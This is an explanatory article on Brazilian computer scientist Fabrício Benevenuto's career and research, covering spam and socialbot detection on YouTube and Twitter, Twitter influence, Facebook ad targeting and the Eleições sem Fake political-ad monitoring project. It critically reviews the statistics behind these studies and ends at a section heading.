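# Fabrício Benevenuto: career and research on social media, elections and misinformation

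## Who is Fabrício Benevenuto, and how did his career develop?

Fabrício Benevenuto is a Brazilian computer scientist who teaches at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte. He measures how people use and abuse social media. He became known around 2010 for methods of detecting spammers on YouTube and Twitter, and for a study of which Twitter users influence others. Since 2017, much of his work has been on political advertising, misinformation and Brazilian elections. He coordinates Eleições sem Fake ("Elections without Fakes"), a UFMG project that builds tools for monitoring political content.

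Most of this research starts with a crawl, the automatic collection of public data from a website or social network. A crawl usually collects far more than anyone can read, so people label a sample by hand, for example by marking each account as a spammer or not. A supervised classifier then learns from these examples and sorts the remaining cases, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the labels.

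### Student years at UFMG

Benevenuto earned his bachelor's degree in 2004, his master's in 2006 and his doctorate in 2010, all in computer science at UFMG. These dates come from FAPESP, the São Paulo state research funding agency, which took them from Lattes, Brazil's national database of researchers' CVs. According to his homepage, he was on UFMG's team in the ACM contests, where student teams race to solve algorithmic problems, from 2002 to 2004 and coached it in 2005.

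His first papers dealt with internet infrastructure. The oldest on his publication list, from August 2003, is about Web caches, which keep copies of popular pages close to users so that fewer requests have to travel to the original server. In 2005, Benevenuto wrote about the rules that decide which copies to discard when a cache is full. Another of his cache studies, on how much requests keep returning to the same pages as they pass through several layers of caches, took second place in an undergraduate research contest that year.

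While working on caches, he also studied peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers swap files directly. He published an evaluation of several designs in 2004 with José Ismael Jr. and Jussara Almeida, a computer scientist at UFMG. In 2006 he and five co-authors examined how incentives for users affect the spread of polluted content, meaning corrupt or mislabeled files. In 2010 he used the word "pollution" again in the title of an article about junk on video sites, *Video Pollution on the Web*.

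From 2006 to 2008, Benevenuto studied Xen, a program that lets one physical computer behave like several separate ones (virtual machines). Running programs this way makes them somewhat slower, and his papers measured the slowdown and modelled how applications perform on Xen. He also helped write VEPMon, a tool for monitoring virtual machines.

Virgílio Almeida co-authored nearly all of the Xen work and most of the cache work. He had received his doctorate from Vanderbilt University in the United States in 1987, and FAPESP lists "workload characterization and modeling" among his subjects. Characterising a workload means recording the requests that reach a system and describing statistically how often they arrive, how they cluster and which requests tend to follow others. Engineers do this to decide how large a server they need. Almeida's students later took much the same approach to studying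 people's behaviour.

### The doctorate and the move to social networks

Benevenuto switched to social networks from another thesis topic. In the acknowledgements of Souza (2010), *Uma análise empírica de interações em redes sociais* (he signed it with his full name, Fabrício Benevenuto de Souza), he credits a colleague, Fernando, with a decisive part in the change. This is presumably Fernando Duarte, his co-author on the cache papers and the first author of the group's earliest YouTube study, in 2007.

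Benevenuto gives his warmest thanks to Virgílio Almeida, who had supported him since his undergraduate years. Almeida paid for research and travel, brought in outside collaborators and let him co-supervise students while he was still a student himself. The title page names Almeida as supervisor, but UFMG's online catalogue entry for Souza, dated 12 March 2010, lists "Sue Mon" as the advisor and has Almeida's name among the subject keywords. That looks like a data-entry error, and the title page is the better authority.

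Jussara Almeida and another UFMG professor, Marcos Gonçalves, co-wrote several of the papers that make up the thesis, and both sat on the examining committee. Benevenuto's longest partnership has been with Jussara Almeida, from the peer-to-peer study of 2004 to a 2023 paper on helping fact-checkers with images from WhatsApp. Virgílio Almeida co-wrote papers with him from 2005 to 2018.

One half of the thesis applies the older methods of workload characterisation to users instead of servers. The researchers obtained a record of every click by people who reached four social networks (Orkut, MySpace, Hi5 and LinkedIn) through a single gateway site. They modelled when sessions began and how long they lasted, and calculated the probability that a user would go from any one activity, such as looking at a photo, to any other. *Uma Análise Empírica de Interações em Redes Sociais*, a short summary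 of the thesis that Benevenuto and Almeida wrote in 2011, reports that 92% of the interactions on Orkut were silent, meaning that someone looked at another person's content without leaving a message or comment. About a fifth of the content that people viewed did not belong to their immediate friends.

Earlier researchers had reconstructed behaviour from users' public messages, so they missed most of what users were doing. The 92% figure also affects how to read the rest of Benevenuto's work, because crawls collect only what people post and so miss the same activity. He has relied on crawls for most of his career, since few researchers get access to click records.

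The other half of the thesis was about YouTube and ended with a classifier for spammers, which led to a US patent application. By May 2011, the papers the thesis was based on had more than 300 citations in total.

During his doctorate, Benevenuto also worked abroad as a research intern at HP Labs in Palo Alto, California, and at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken, Germany. His hosts at MPI-SWS, Krishna Gummadi and Meeyoung Cha, became his main research partners outside Brazil. Cha co-authored the click study, published in November 2009. The following year she was first author of the paper on influence in Twitter, whose other authors included Benevenuto and Gummadi and which later won a prize. Cha and Benevenuto published together until 2014, and Gummadi and Benevenuto until at least 2019.

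### Ouro Preto and the return to Belo Horizonte

After his doctorate, Benevenuto spent two years as an assistant professor at the Federal University of Ouro Preto (UFOP), also in Minas Gerais, where he coordinated the graduate programme. He was certainly there in 2011, when he taught a short course with Almeida and Silva on collecting and analysing data from social networks (*Explorando Redes Sociais Online*, 2011). He gave versions of this course at several Brazilian conferences between 2010 and 2012.

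The teaching met a need. Sociologists and anthropologists had long studied social networks through surveys and interviews, which kept their samples small. A crawl removes that limit, but a careless one collects an unrepresentative part of the network. Benevenuto and Almeida argue that a sound study often has to cover the whole network, which can mean millions of people and billions of links between them.

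The year Benevenuto returned to UFMG is uncertain. His two years at Ouro Preto, after a doctorate in March 2010, suggest 2012 or 2013. By February 2014 he was co-supervising Douglas Castilho Braz's master's thesis at UFMG, *Uma metodologia para a predição de afinidades e formação de grupos* (Braz, 2014). This doesn't confirm that he had returned, because an academic from another university could also have co-supervised it.

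Several of his students from these years became long-term co-authors. Johnnatan Messias worked with him on Twitter bots from 2012, and in 2019 they co-authored work on a system for monitoring WhatsApp. Julio Reis's doctoral thesis on the automatic detection of fake news, which Benevenuto supervised, won a national prize in 2021. Flavio Figueiredo studied under Benevenuto and Jussara Almeida, researching how YouTube videos become popular, and is now a professor in the same department.

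In the middle of the decade, the group worked on varied subjects, most consistently sentiment analysis, which uses software to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Benevenuto and his students compared the existing methods, put them on a public website, iFeel, in 2014, and published a larger benchmark, SentiBench, in 2016. The group's papers from 2015 and 2016 show little sign of the later work on elections, and also cover the Brazilian air network, data from a football video game and predicting the results of mixed martial arts fights.

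### Germany again, and misinformation

In 2017 Benevenuto returned to MPI-SWS as a visiting professor and stayed into 2018. Germany's Humboldt Foundation funded the visit through a fellowship for experienced researchers. His papers with Gummadi from around this time, on the political leaning of news outlets and how advertisers can target people on Facebook, led him towards research on elections.

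From 1 August 2019 to 31 July 2020, Benevenuto held a residency at UFMG's Institute for Advanced Transdisciplinary Studies. According to UFMG, his project started from the abuse of Facebook advertisements in the 2016 American election and of WhatsApp in the 2018 Brazilian election. He proposed to collect large amounts of data from such platforms, make political campaigning on them more transparent, and work out how disinformation campaigns had operated in Brazil.

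Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Researchers can use data from a messaging group to show that a false story reached thousands of people, but they can seldom tell whether the people who shared it believed it. So "misinformation" is usually the safer word for what Benevenuto's group measures, even where a campaign seems the most likely explanation.

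### Honours

Benevenuto won the 2011 CAPES thesis award for computer science. CAPES, the federal agency for postgraduate education, gives the award each year to the best Brazilian doctoral thesis in each field. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body of researchers who study threats to public information, calls the award "the most important Brazilian award of its kind" in its profile of him. UFMG had already picked the thesis as its best in computer science for 2010, and it was one of six finalists in a separate national thesis contest in 2011.

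The Brazilian Academy of Sciences elected Benevenuto an affiliate member for 2013 to 2017, a distinction for younger researchers. The academy's general assembly elects affiliates to a regional section for a fixed term, according to Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC, 2013). Since 2013 Benevenuto has also held a productivity grant, which CNPq, the national research council, awards based on researchers' output.

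Benevenuto later shared two prizes for individual papers. In 2020, his 2010 paper on Twitter influence, written with Cha, Hamed Haddadi and Gummadi, won the test-of-time award of ICWSM, the main academic conference on the Web and social media. The award recognizes work that still matters years after publication. He and five colleagues also won the CNIL-Inria Privacy Protection Prize for *Facebook Ads Monitor*, a paper on their system for auditing political advertisements. France's data protection authority and its national institute for computer science give this prize for research that helps to protect personal data. The paper was also nominated for best paper at the Web Conference, where they presented it in April 2020.

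At the time of the residency, UFMG credited him with more than 9,500 citations and an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of his papers had at least 37 citations each. In 2016 he co-wrote an article about the h-index, *The H-Index Paradox: Your Coauthors Have a Higher H-index than You Do*.

### Present position

Benevenuto's homepage calls him an associate professor but adds "Professor Adjunto" in brackets, which is the rank below in Brazil. The bracketed title is probably out of date. UFMG's *Comissões/Representações* (2021), a departmental staff list, gives his rank as "Associado D II", the second of four levels of associate professor, which is the rank just below full professor. He may well have been promoted since. In 2023 he represented the coordinators of postgraduate studies at a departmental meeting, according to UFMG's *Ata da 651ª Reunião da Câmara Departamental* (2023).

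On his homepage, Benevenuto describes himself as a current member of TikTok's Safety Advisory Council, but the page is undated and lists no papers later than 2023. He also doesn't specify which council he joined. TikTok (2024) counted nine regional councils and another for the United States, made up of outside experts in matters such as youth safety, free expression and hate speech. He was probably a member around 2023, but it is unclear whether he still is. This has some bearing on how one reads his work, since he has built much of his career on examining platforms from the outside.

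## What did his early studies of YouTube and Twitter find?

Benevenuto's two main spam studies, of YouTube in 2009 and Twitter in 2010, used the same method. He and his co-authors crawled each site, labelled a set of accounts, and described each labelled account with numbers called features, such as how often the person posts. They then trained a classifier to learn which combinations of features are associated with spam.

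Both studies used a support vector machine, a classifier that treats each account as a point in space, with one dimension per feature, and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The researchers split the labelled accounts into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. The detection rate is the share of spammers the classifier catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags.

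### Spammers and promoters on YouTube

In 2008, YouTube users could reply to a video with a video of their own. Spammers posted unrelated replies, such as advertisements, under popular videos to attract some of their viewers. Other users, whom the researchers called promoters, posted many replies to a single video to push it up YouTube's list of most-answered videos. Some posted about a hundred replies in a row, which were often zero seconds long.

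For *Detecting Spammers and Content Promoters in Online Video Social Networks* (2009), Benevenuto, Rodrigues and colleagues started with the owners of the 100 most-answered videos and followed the replies outwards for a week, which gave them 264,460 users. A purely random sample would have contained very few spammers, so they combined three samples: 400 users with different levels of activity, a set of suspects they found by browsing replies to the top 100 videos, and 300 random users who had replied to those videos.

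Three volunteers watched every video reply by each selected user and voted on a label, with instructions to give people the benefit of the doubt. They agreed on about 97% of the videos. After dropping closed accounts, the researchers had 829 users: 641 legitimate, 157 spammers and 31 promoters.

Of the 60 features, 42 described videos (such as their views, ratings and length), ten described the user's habits, and eight described the user's place in the network of replies. The most useful feature was the total number of views of the videos a user had replied to. Spammers replied to popular videos and promoters to obscure ones, with legitimate users in between. The researchers could drop the 40 weakest features, including all the network ones, without noticeably worse results. Dropping the network features saves computation, because some of them require processing the whole graph.

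The classifier sorted each class as follows:

| True class | Labelled promoter | Labelled spammer | Labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Spammers | 1.4% | 56.7% | 41.9% |
| Legitimate users | 0.3% | 5.0% | 94.7% |

The result for promoters is impressive but is based on 31 people. The result for spammers is much weaker, since the program misclassified more than two in five of them as legitimate users. Many of these spammers posted spam only occasionally and otherwise behaved like legitimate users. Overall, the program classified almost 88% of users correctly, but labeling every user as legitimate would have been correct for 77%.

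An administrator could make the classifier stricter or more lenient. A strict setting caught 71% of spammers but wrongly flagged 9% of legitimate users, while a lenient one caught only 24% of spammers and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate users. Benevenuto and colleagues suggested the lenient setting for sending automatic warnings and the strict one where a person would check each case.

The researchers also found that 18 of the 31 promoters posted slowly and worked in groups, which made each one less conspicuous. They found hundreds more promoters by looking at who else had replied to the promoted videos. They expected spammers to adapt, for example by using fake accounts to forge some of the features, so the program would need continual retraining on relabelled accounts.

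### Spammers on Twitter, and what a false-alarm rate means

On Twitter, spammers attached the keywords of a trending topic to tweets that linked to something unrelated. Benevenuto and three co-authors presented *Detecting Spammers on Twitter* in July 2010. They looked at users who had tweeted links about one of three popular topics of 2009: Michael Jackson's death, the singer Susan Boyle and the hashtag #musicmonday. Volunteers labelled 8,207 of these users and found 355 spammers. For training and testing, the researchers used all the spammers and 710 randomly chosen non-spammers.

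This time they could use the text, so 39 of the 62 features described the content of the tweets and the other 23 described the user's behaviour. The most useful features were the share of a user's tweets that contained a link and the age of the account, since spammers' accounts tended to be new. The classifier correctly identified 70.1% of the spammers and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the other users.

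With a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, the share of flagged accounts that really are spammers depends on how common spammers are. In the test data, one account in three was a spammer, so about 91% of flagged accounts were spammers. Spammers are rarer on a real network, so the share would be lower there. How common they are also varies with the group of users sampled. In the YouTube study, 10 of the 392 usable accounts in the sample by activity level were spammers, compared with 29 of 284 among random users who had replied to the top videos.

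Suppose someone runs the Twitter classifier on 1,000 accounts. The shares of spammers in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the counts are rounded:

| Assumed share of spammers | Spammers caught | Legitimate users flagged | Flagged accounts that are spammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (100 accounts) | 70 | 32 | 70 of 102, about two thirds |
| 1% (10 accounts) | 7 | 36 | 7 of 43, about one in six |

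The classifier is equally good in both rows. But at 1%, a company that suspended every flagged account would suspend about five innocent users for each spammer. The example also assumes that the two rates hold for Twitter users in general, which may not be true because the researchers tested the classifier only on people who had posted links about trending topics.

### What crawls miss

The click study from Benevenuto's doctorate, *Characterizing User Behavior in Online Social Networks* (2009), found that 92% of activity on Orkut was browsing. It also measured how much of people's relationships a crawl misses. Benevenuto, Rodrigues and colleagues had records of 37,024 users over 12 days and also crawled the Orkut users' friend lists.

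The Orkut users had 211 friends on average. Over the 12 days, the average user interacted with 3.2 people, counting views of photos and profiles, but with only 0.2 through visible actions such as writing a message. While 55% of users interacted with somebody, 47% did so only in ways that others couldn't see. Data on visible actions alone would therefore have left out 85% of the users who interacted with anyone. Users with many friends interacted with about as many friends as users with few did.

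If anything, these figures understate silent contact, because the researchers didn't count updates that users saw on their own homepages. But the 92% is a share of page requests. Looking through a photo album takes dozens of requests and writing a heartfelt message takes very few, so the figure is a poor measure of how much each activity mattered to people.

The sample was also narrow. Orkut accounted for 98% of the requests and Brazil for 71% of the internet addresses, and most people used the gateway site only once in the 12 days. Still, Jiang, Wilson and colleagues started their study of the Chinese network Renren from the same basic point, that most interactions are passive and the usual measurements miss them.

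### Followers and influence

*Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010), the prize-winning paper that Benevenuto co-wrote, compared a user's number of followers, the most visible sign of importance on Twitter, with how often others retweeted the user (passed on the user's tweets) and how often they mentioned the user by name. The paper used followers to measure popularity, retweets to measure the value of what someone posts, and mentions to measure the value of the person's name.

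Twitter's staff let 58 of the researchers' servers collect data on a large scale. The crawl covered nearly 55 million accounts, 1.96 billion follower links and 1.76 billion tweets. The researchers then ranked the 6.2 million users who had posted at least ten tweets and had a valid screen name, once by each measure, and compared the rankings in pairs using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (N³ − N)

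Here xᵢ and yᵢ are user i's positions in the two rankings and N is the number of users. If the rankings are identical, every difference is zero and ρ is 1. ρ is −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Measures compared | All users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and retweets | 0.549 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.638 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
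| Retweets and mentions | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.605 |

Across all users, rankings by followers, retweets and mentions seem to agree fairly well. Cha and colleagues attribute this to the many obscure accounts with few followers and no retweets or mentions, which tie at the bottom of every list. Among well-followed users, those with more retweets still tended to get more mentions, but the number of followers was only weakly related to either. Only Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy were in the top 20 on all three measures. News organisations such as CNN and politicians such as Barack Obama were among the most followed. Services that collect news and links did well on retweets, and celebrities got the most mentions.

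The paper's subtitle, *The Million Follower Fallacy*, comes from Adi Avnit, who had pointed out that some people follow their followers out of politeness and that many don't read all the tweets they receive. The data fit this explanation but don't test it, because a crawl can't show which tweets people read.

The weak correlations may partly reflect the method. The most followed accounts differ less in follower count than users in general do, and studying only those accounts tends to lower a correlation. The researchers got similar results when they picked the top users by retweets or mentions instead, but that also narrows the range. Follower count is therefore a poor guide to which already popular users will get a response, but the evidence that it indicates "very little" about influence in general is weaker.

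None of the three measures shows persuasion. People retweet things they already agree with, and they mention people they dislike. To show that a tweet changed someone's mind, a researcher would need to know what that person thought beforehand and what they would have thought without it. The most-retweeted accounts also did well across unrelated topics (the Iranian election, swine flu and Michael Jackson's death), which shows that they had a wide reach but not that anyone came to believe them.

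Cha and colleagues went further and concluded that people gain influence through "concerted effort", such as sticking to one subject. They based this partly on 60 users, whom they picked for having the most followers among those who tweeted about only one of the three news topics. In a separate analysis of 233 users who ranked highest over Twitter's whole history, they acknowledged that studying people who had already become popular doesn't establish causes. The same objection applies to the 60, since many others may have made the same effort without gaining influence.

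Experiments can do better than crawls. For *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), Robert Bond and colleagues showed randomly chosen Facebook users different messages about voting on the day of an American election and checked a sample against public voting records. People who saw that their friends had voted were slightly more likely to vote. Unlike a crawl, the experiment needed Facebook's cooperation.

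### Buying into the numbers: link farming and socialbots

In *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network* (2012), Ghosh, Viswanath, Benevenuto and colleagues studied how spammers raised their follower counts. They identified more than 40,000 spam accounts, according to MPI-SWS's *Understanding linking strategies of spammers in Twitter*, and analysed the accounts' links to other users.

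Most of the follow links to spammers came from a small group of users who followed back anyone who followed them. The researchers called these users "social capitalists" because they collected followers to raise their own standing. The spam classifiers treat spam as a property of single accounts, but these spammers depended on other users' desire for followers. Suspending the spammers would not have ended the habit of following back.

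The researchers proposed a ranking that lowers users' scores for linking to spammers, to discourage them from following back indiscriminately. MPI-SWS's *Understanding spammer infiltration in social networks and defending against collusion attacks* describes this as an effective remedy. But its effect on behaviour is a prediction. Users would have had to know and care about the ranking before they changed whom they followed.

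Benevenuto's group also used socialbots, automated accounts that pose as people, to test Twitter's weaknesses. In *You followed my bot!* (2013), Johnnatan Messias, Benevenuto and two co-authors ran a few bots to see how they would score on Klout and Twitalyzer, commercial services that rated users' influence. A bot could earn a high score with very simple behaviour, so marketers who used these scores to choose spokespeople could have paid for a bot.

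Carlos Freitas, Benevenuto and two colleagues ran a larger experiment, *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2015). They created 120 bots that differed in traits such as how active they were and whom they approached, and compared how many followers and responses each kind attracted over a month. Even simple bots gained followers and drew replies, and Twitter suspended only 38 of the 120. The bots could get attention, but as with the human accounts in the 2010 study, that doesn't mean they changed anyone's opinion.

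### What has changed since

YouTube withdrew video replies in 2013 and Orkut closed in 2014, so nobody can run the YouTube classifier or repeat the Orkut study on the same services. The Twitter percentages describe spammers in 2009, who had little reason to try to evade the detection method because it didn't exist yet.

Later research has also cast doubt on the hand labelling that the spam studies depend on. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Stefano Cresci and colleagues found that people recognised only about a quarter of newer Twitter spambots that imitated ordinary users. A classifier trained on such labels would learn the labellers' mistakes. Cresci and colleagues saw more promise in looking for groups of accounts that behave suspiciously alike, which is similar to how Benevenuto's team had found the hidden promoters on YouTube.

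The method remained useful for longer than the results. Benevenuto's group reused it in 2013 to detect spam in reviews of places, and later to identify political advertisements.

Paul, Puscher and Strufe were already complaining in 2015, in *The User Behavior in Facebook and its Development from 2009 until 2014*, that researchers could get little information on how people behave on social networks. Twitter was long the exception, because researchers could collect large numbers of public tweets for free. In 2023, under Elon Musk, the company ended free research access and began charging prices that few university groups can pay. Most of them now can't carry out a crawl like the one from 2009, which collected billions of links and tweets, or properly check whether its findings still hold.

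## Why did he turn to elections, and what did he find about political advertising?

Benevenuto was mostly enthusiastic about social media when he began studying spam and bots. In *Propagandas nas redes sociais e o problema da desinformação*, an article for the magazine *Computação Brasil*, Benevenuto (2020) recalled the mood at Ouro Preto in 2011 as euphoric. The Arab Spring had made social networks look like tools of liberation. He founded a study group called NERDs (from the Portuguese for "social network studies centre"), where students held long brainstorming sessions on what the networks could offer. Security gradually became part of the work, first through spam and then bots, and by 2020 he worked almost entirely on online hate and disinformation.

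Benevenuto says the American election of 2016 ended the euphoria. He couldn't understand how anyone believed that a paedophile ring operated out of a pizzeria until the Brazilian election of 2018 made it clear to him. The change was probably more gradual, since he had published a paper on the targets of online hate in May 2016, six months before the American vote. But the election did decide what he worked on next. He spent his 2017 sabbatical at MPI-SWS trying to find out how advertisers could abuse Facebook.

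### Choosing who sees an advertisement

Facebook offered advertisers three ways to choose an audience. They could pick attributes, such as an age group or an interest in tennis. They could upload names, phone numbers or email addresses, which Facebook matched to accounts to make a "custom audience". Or they could ask for a "look-alike" audience of people who resembled those on such a list. After a scandal over ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", Facebook banned that attribute in ads for housing, jobs and financial services.

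Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, argued that the ban was far from enough. Benevenuto and Gummadi were among the nine authors. They proposed judging an ad by the audience it selects, whatever the advertiser's method or intention. For any group, such as women, they calculate a ratio:

r = (share of the group that the ad targets) / (share of everyone else that the ad targets)

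Disparity compares the shares of two groups that an ad targets, counting only people to whom the ad is relevant. It is the larger share divided by the smaller, so leaving a group out counts as much as singling it out. A job ad that targeted 30% of suitable men and 20% of suitable women would have a disparity of 1.5, above the 1.25 they suggested as a reasonable limit.

To test custom audiences, they downloaded North Carolina's public voter file, with 7.5 million records, and uploaded random lists of 10,000 voters from one group at a time. They ran no ads, relying instead on the audience sizes that Facebook estimates before an advertiser pays. Facebook could reach between 57% and 71% of the people on each list.

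| List uploaded | Group's share of all voters | Share of the reachable audience in the group, according to Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.8% | 91.4% |
| Black voters | 22.4% | 82.5% |
| Hispanic voters | 2.2% | 50.8% |
| Asian voters | 1.0% | 28.8% |

The low figures for Hispanic and Asian voters probably reflect Facebook's data more than the method. Everyone on the Asian list had registered as Asian, so the accounts Facebook matched to it must have belonged mostly to Asian people, whether or not Facebook had classified them that way.

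Harmless-looking attributes could also produce a skewed audience. Targeting users whom Facebook classed as "very conservative" was about five times as likely to select a white voter as a voter of another race. Facebook's suggestion tool, which listed attributes similar to a given one, made skewed audiences easier to find. Starting from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, Speicher and colleagues used the tool to reach "The Sean Hannity Show", at 95%, in six steps. These findings show that advertisers could target people this way, but not how often they did.

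### The Russia-linked advertisements

In May 2018, Democrats on a congressional intelligence committee released 3,517 Facebook ads linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda group. The release included each ad's cost, clicks and targeting instructions. Benevenuto and his colleagues used the ads to study a real campaign in *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Saha et al., 2018).

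The ads cost $34.50 on average and about $121,000 in total, and more than a quarter seem never to have run. The median click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) was 10.8%, while a marketing company put the average for Facebook ads at 0.9%. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the targeting was very efficient. That may be right, but people are also more likely to click on a post about a cause they care about than on an ad for a bank. About 29% of the ads date from 2017, after the election.

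The researchers then picked 485 pre-election ads that ranked in the top tenth for cost, views, clicks or click-through rate, and surveyed 2,886 Americans about them. One survey asked whether people would report an ad to the platform, another whether they approved of it, and a third whether they saw false claims in it. For each ad, the researchers measured the gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean gap was 0.34 for approval, 0.24 for reporting and 0.17 for false claims.

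Ribeiro and colleagues call the reactions starkly polarised, which is too strong for the average ad. Each ad had about 15 respondents per survey, roughly six of them liberals and six conservatives. Even if 30% of each side would report an ad, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2 between groups that small, close to the 0.24 they found. The approval result is harder to explain by chance, and some ads clearly did divide people.

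To find out whom the ads could have reached, the team entered the original targeting instructions into Facebook's advertising system, again without running any ads. About 70% of the ads had audiences with a larger share of African Americans than Facebook's American users as a whole. Approval of an ad tended to be higher among the political group it targeted (correlations of 0.41 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives), and willingness to report it slightly lower (−0.17 and −0.15). The correlation for spotting false claims was not significant. So the audiences were fairly sympathetic, but the evidence that they were less likely to report the ads or spot false claims is weak.

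### Donated advertisements and the fear of hidden money

For the 2018 election, Brazil allowed paid political promotion on social networks for the first time. Only candidates, parties and coalitions could buy it. Supporters could post in favour of a candidate but couldn't pay Facebook to promote their posts, and companies couldn't donate to campaigns. Each ad had to carry the words "Propaganda Eleitoral" (electoral advertising) and the tax number of the person or organisation responsible, and campaigns had to declare the spending to the TSE.

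Benevenuto worried that a supporter or a company could pay Facebook directly for ads that helped a candidate, so the money would never enter the campaign's accounts. Brazilians call such undeclared money *caixa dois*, or "second cash box". The courts usually act when a rival complains, and a rival can't complain about an ad that Facebook shows only to other people.

In April 2018 he made this argument in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* with two law professors, Ricardo Campos and Juliano Maranhão. The title, "Fake news e a crônica do caixa 2 anunciado", plays on García Márquez's *Chronicle of a Death Foretold*. They predicted that Facebook ads would become a slush fund in that year's election if nobody acted. Benevenuto says the article got more attention than anything else in the campaign to publicise the project, and he later spoke on the subject in the Senate.

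Eleições sem Fake started as a way to make these ads visible. Benevenuto and his students adapted AdAnalyst, a browser extension hosted at MPI-SWS, for Brazilian volunteers. The extension copied the text, picture and link from posts that Facebook had marked "Patrocinado" (sponsored), along with Facebook's partial explanation of why the user was seeing the ad. It didn't collect friend lists, likes or ordinary posts. The first volunteers were friends and family. Computer scientists elsewhere publicized the project, and a long BBC report brought the number of volunteers above 2,000.

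Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, described the group behind Eleições sem Fake as five researchers and students. InternetLab (2018), a Brazilian research centre, also collected political ads from the same election, using its own tool, Você na Mira.

### Facebook Ads Monitor, step by step

The group published its results in *Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020), which later won the privacy prize. Many people installed the extension but never used it, which left 715 active volunteers. Between 14 March and 28 October 2018, the group collected 239,000 different ads from 40,000 advertisers.

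The team trained a classifier to find the political ads. They took 10,000 random examples of political ads from the Ad Library, the public archive of declared political ads that Facebook opened in Brazil shortly before the campaign. They also took 10,000 random ads from the volunteers to serve as non-political examples, and had three students label them. The students agreed on at least 99.5% of these ads and found 233 political ones, which the team moved to the political class.

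The team chose a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns in short runs of words. It turns each word into 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. It then scans three, four or five words at a time and gives the ad a score between 0 and 1. In tests, it was right 94% of the time. Naive Bayes, a much simpler method that ignores word order, was just as accurate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Naive Bayes caught 85% of the political ads and the network caught 78%.

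These figures may overstate how well both programs work, because nearly 98% of the political examples were official campaign ads, full of candidates' ballot numbers and requests for votes. A classifier can learn to recognise those and still miss an ad that promotes a candidate more subtly, which is the kind that someone trying to avoid detection would probably buy.

The researchers then ran the network on 38,110 Portuguese-language ads from the official campaign period, after removing duplicates and the ads used in training. With a strict threshold of 0.97, the network flagged 835 ads from 577 advertisers. The researchers checked 300 of these ads by hand and found that 93% were political. Nineteen weren't, including an ice-cream shop's ad that presented its products as candidates, and two were unclear. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced about 370 mistakes among the 835 flagged ads,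 but the hand check suggests there were about 50. Either the network did better on real ads than in the tests, or the checkers took a broad view of what is political.

The 835 undeclared political ads make up about 2% of all the ads in the sample. Nobody can work out from the volunteers' data what share of political ads went undeclared, because Facebook tagged declared ads differently and the extension missed every one of them. The 2% figure looks sound, since the students had found 2.3% in their random sample without using the classifier. In 2025, Silva and Benevenuto reported in *A Computational Framework for Auditing Targeted Advertising* that a later version of the network flagged 1,133 of the same 38,110 ads, or 3%.

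Undeclared ads weren't always illegal or secret. Ninety of the 835 ads carried the legally required words or tax numbers in their text, although the advertisers hadn't declared them to Facebook. In the hand-checked sample, 232 advertisers had posted clearly political ads, and about four in five were politicians or parties, who were allowed to advertise. Another 15 were news organisations, and 28 were other kinds of advertiser. Silva and colleagues single out just 12 advertisers from these last two groups whose ads were directly political, including an NGO that campaigns against gun violence and a Marxist group that attacked Jair Bolsonaro.

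The study found plenty of careless or evasive labelling by campaigns, but little direct sign of the outside money that Benevenuto had warned about. It doesn't rule out such money, because the researchers could see which page had posted an ad but could infer little about who paid for it, even when the page was in a candidate's name.

Benevenuto concedes that the sample was unrepresentative. Many of the volunteers had presumably heard of the project through the press or university laboratories. The extension worked only in computer browsers, so it missed everything people saw in the phone app. These gaps are especially important for targeted ads, because an advertiser seeking poor voters or evangelicals in the north-east might never have reached any of the 715 volunteers.

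### Did the project put pressure on Facebook?

Benevenuto says that his group's publicity gradually put pressure on Facebook and the Brazilian authorities. According to him, Facebook told the BBC that it planned an archive like the one his group proposed, but that Brazil wouldn't get it in time for the 2018 election, and then made it available there in time after all.

Facebook's public statements are consistent with a change of plan. *Apoiando uma comunidade informada* (2018), the company's slides for the Chamber of Deputies dated 22 May 2018, listed a "view ads" button as expected in Brazil in June and its other ad transparency products as still under construction. By 28 June, Facebook was promising that Brazilians would see which ads were political during the campaign and that all political ads would go into the archive, as quoted in Rádio Cultura Foz's *Redes sociais adotam medidas para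 combater notícias falsas nas eleições* (2018).

But there are other good explanations. Facebook was under heavy pressure in the United States over the Russian ads, and it had launched the same archive there only weeks earlier. In Brazil, the TSE's rules already required platforms to tell users clearly when political content was paid for, which explains the labels, though not the archive. The project may well have helped, especially with the timing, but the evidence for its influence is mainly Benevenuto's own recollection two years later.

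His criticism that the archive lets advertisers decide for themselves whether to declare an ad is better supported. Facebook's enforcement was also unreliable during the 2018 American campaign. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) had volunteers post 477 test ads during that campaign and found systematic errors in how Facebook and Google applied their political advertising rules.

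### Access to advertising data since 2018

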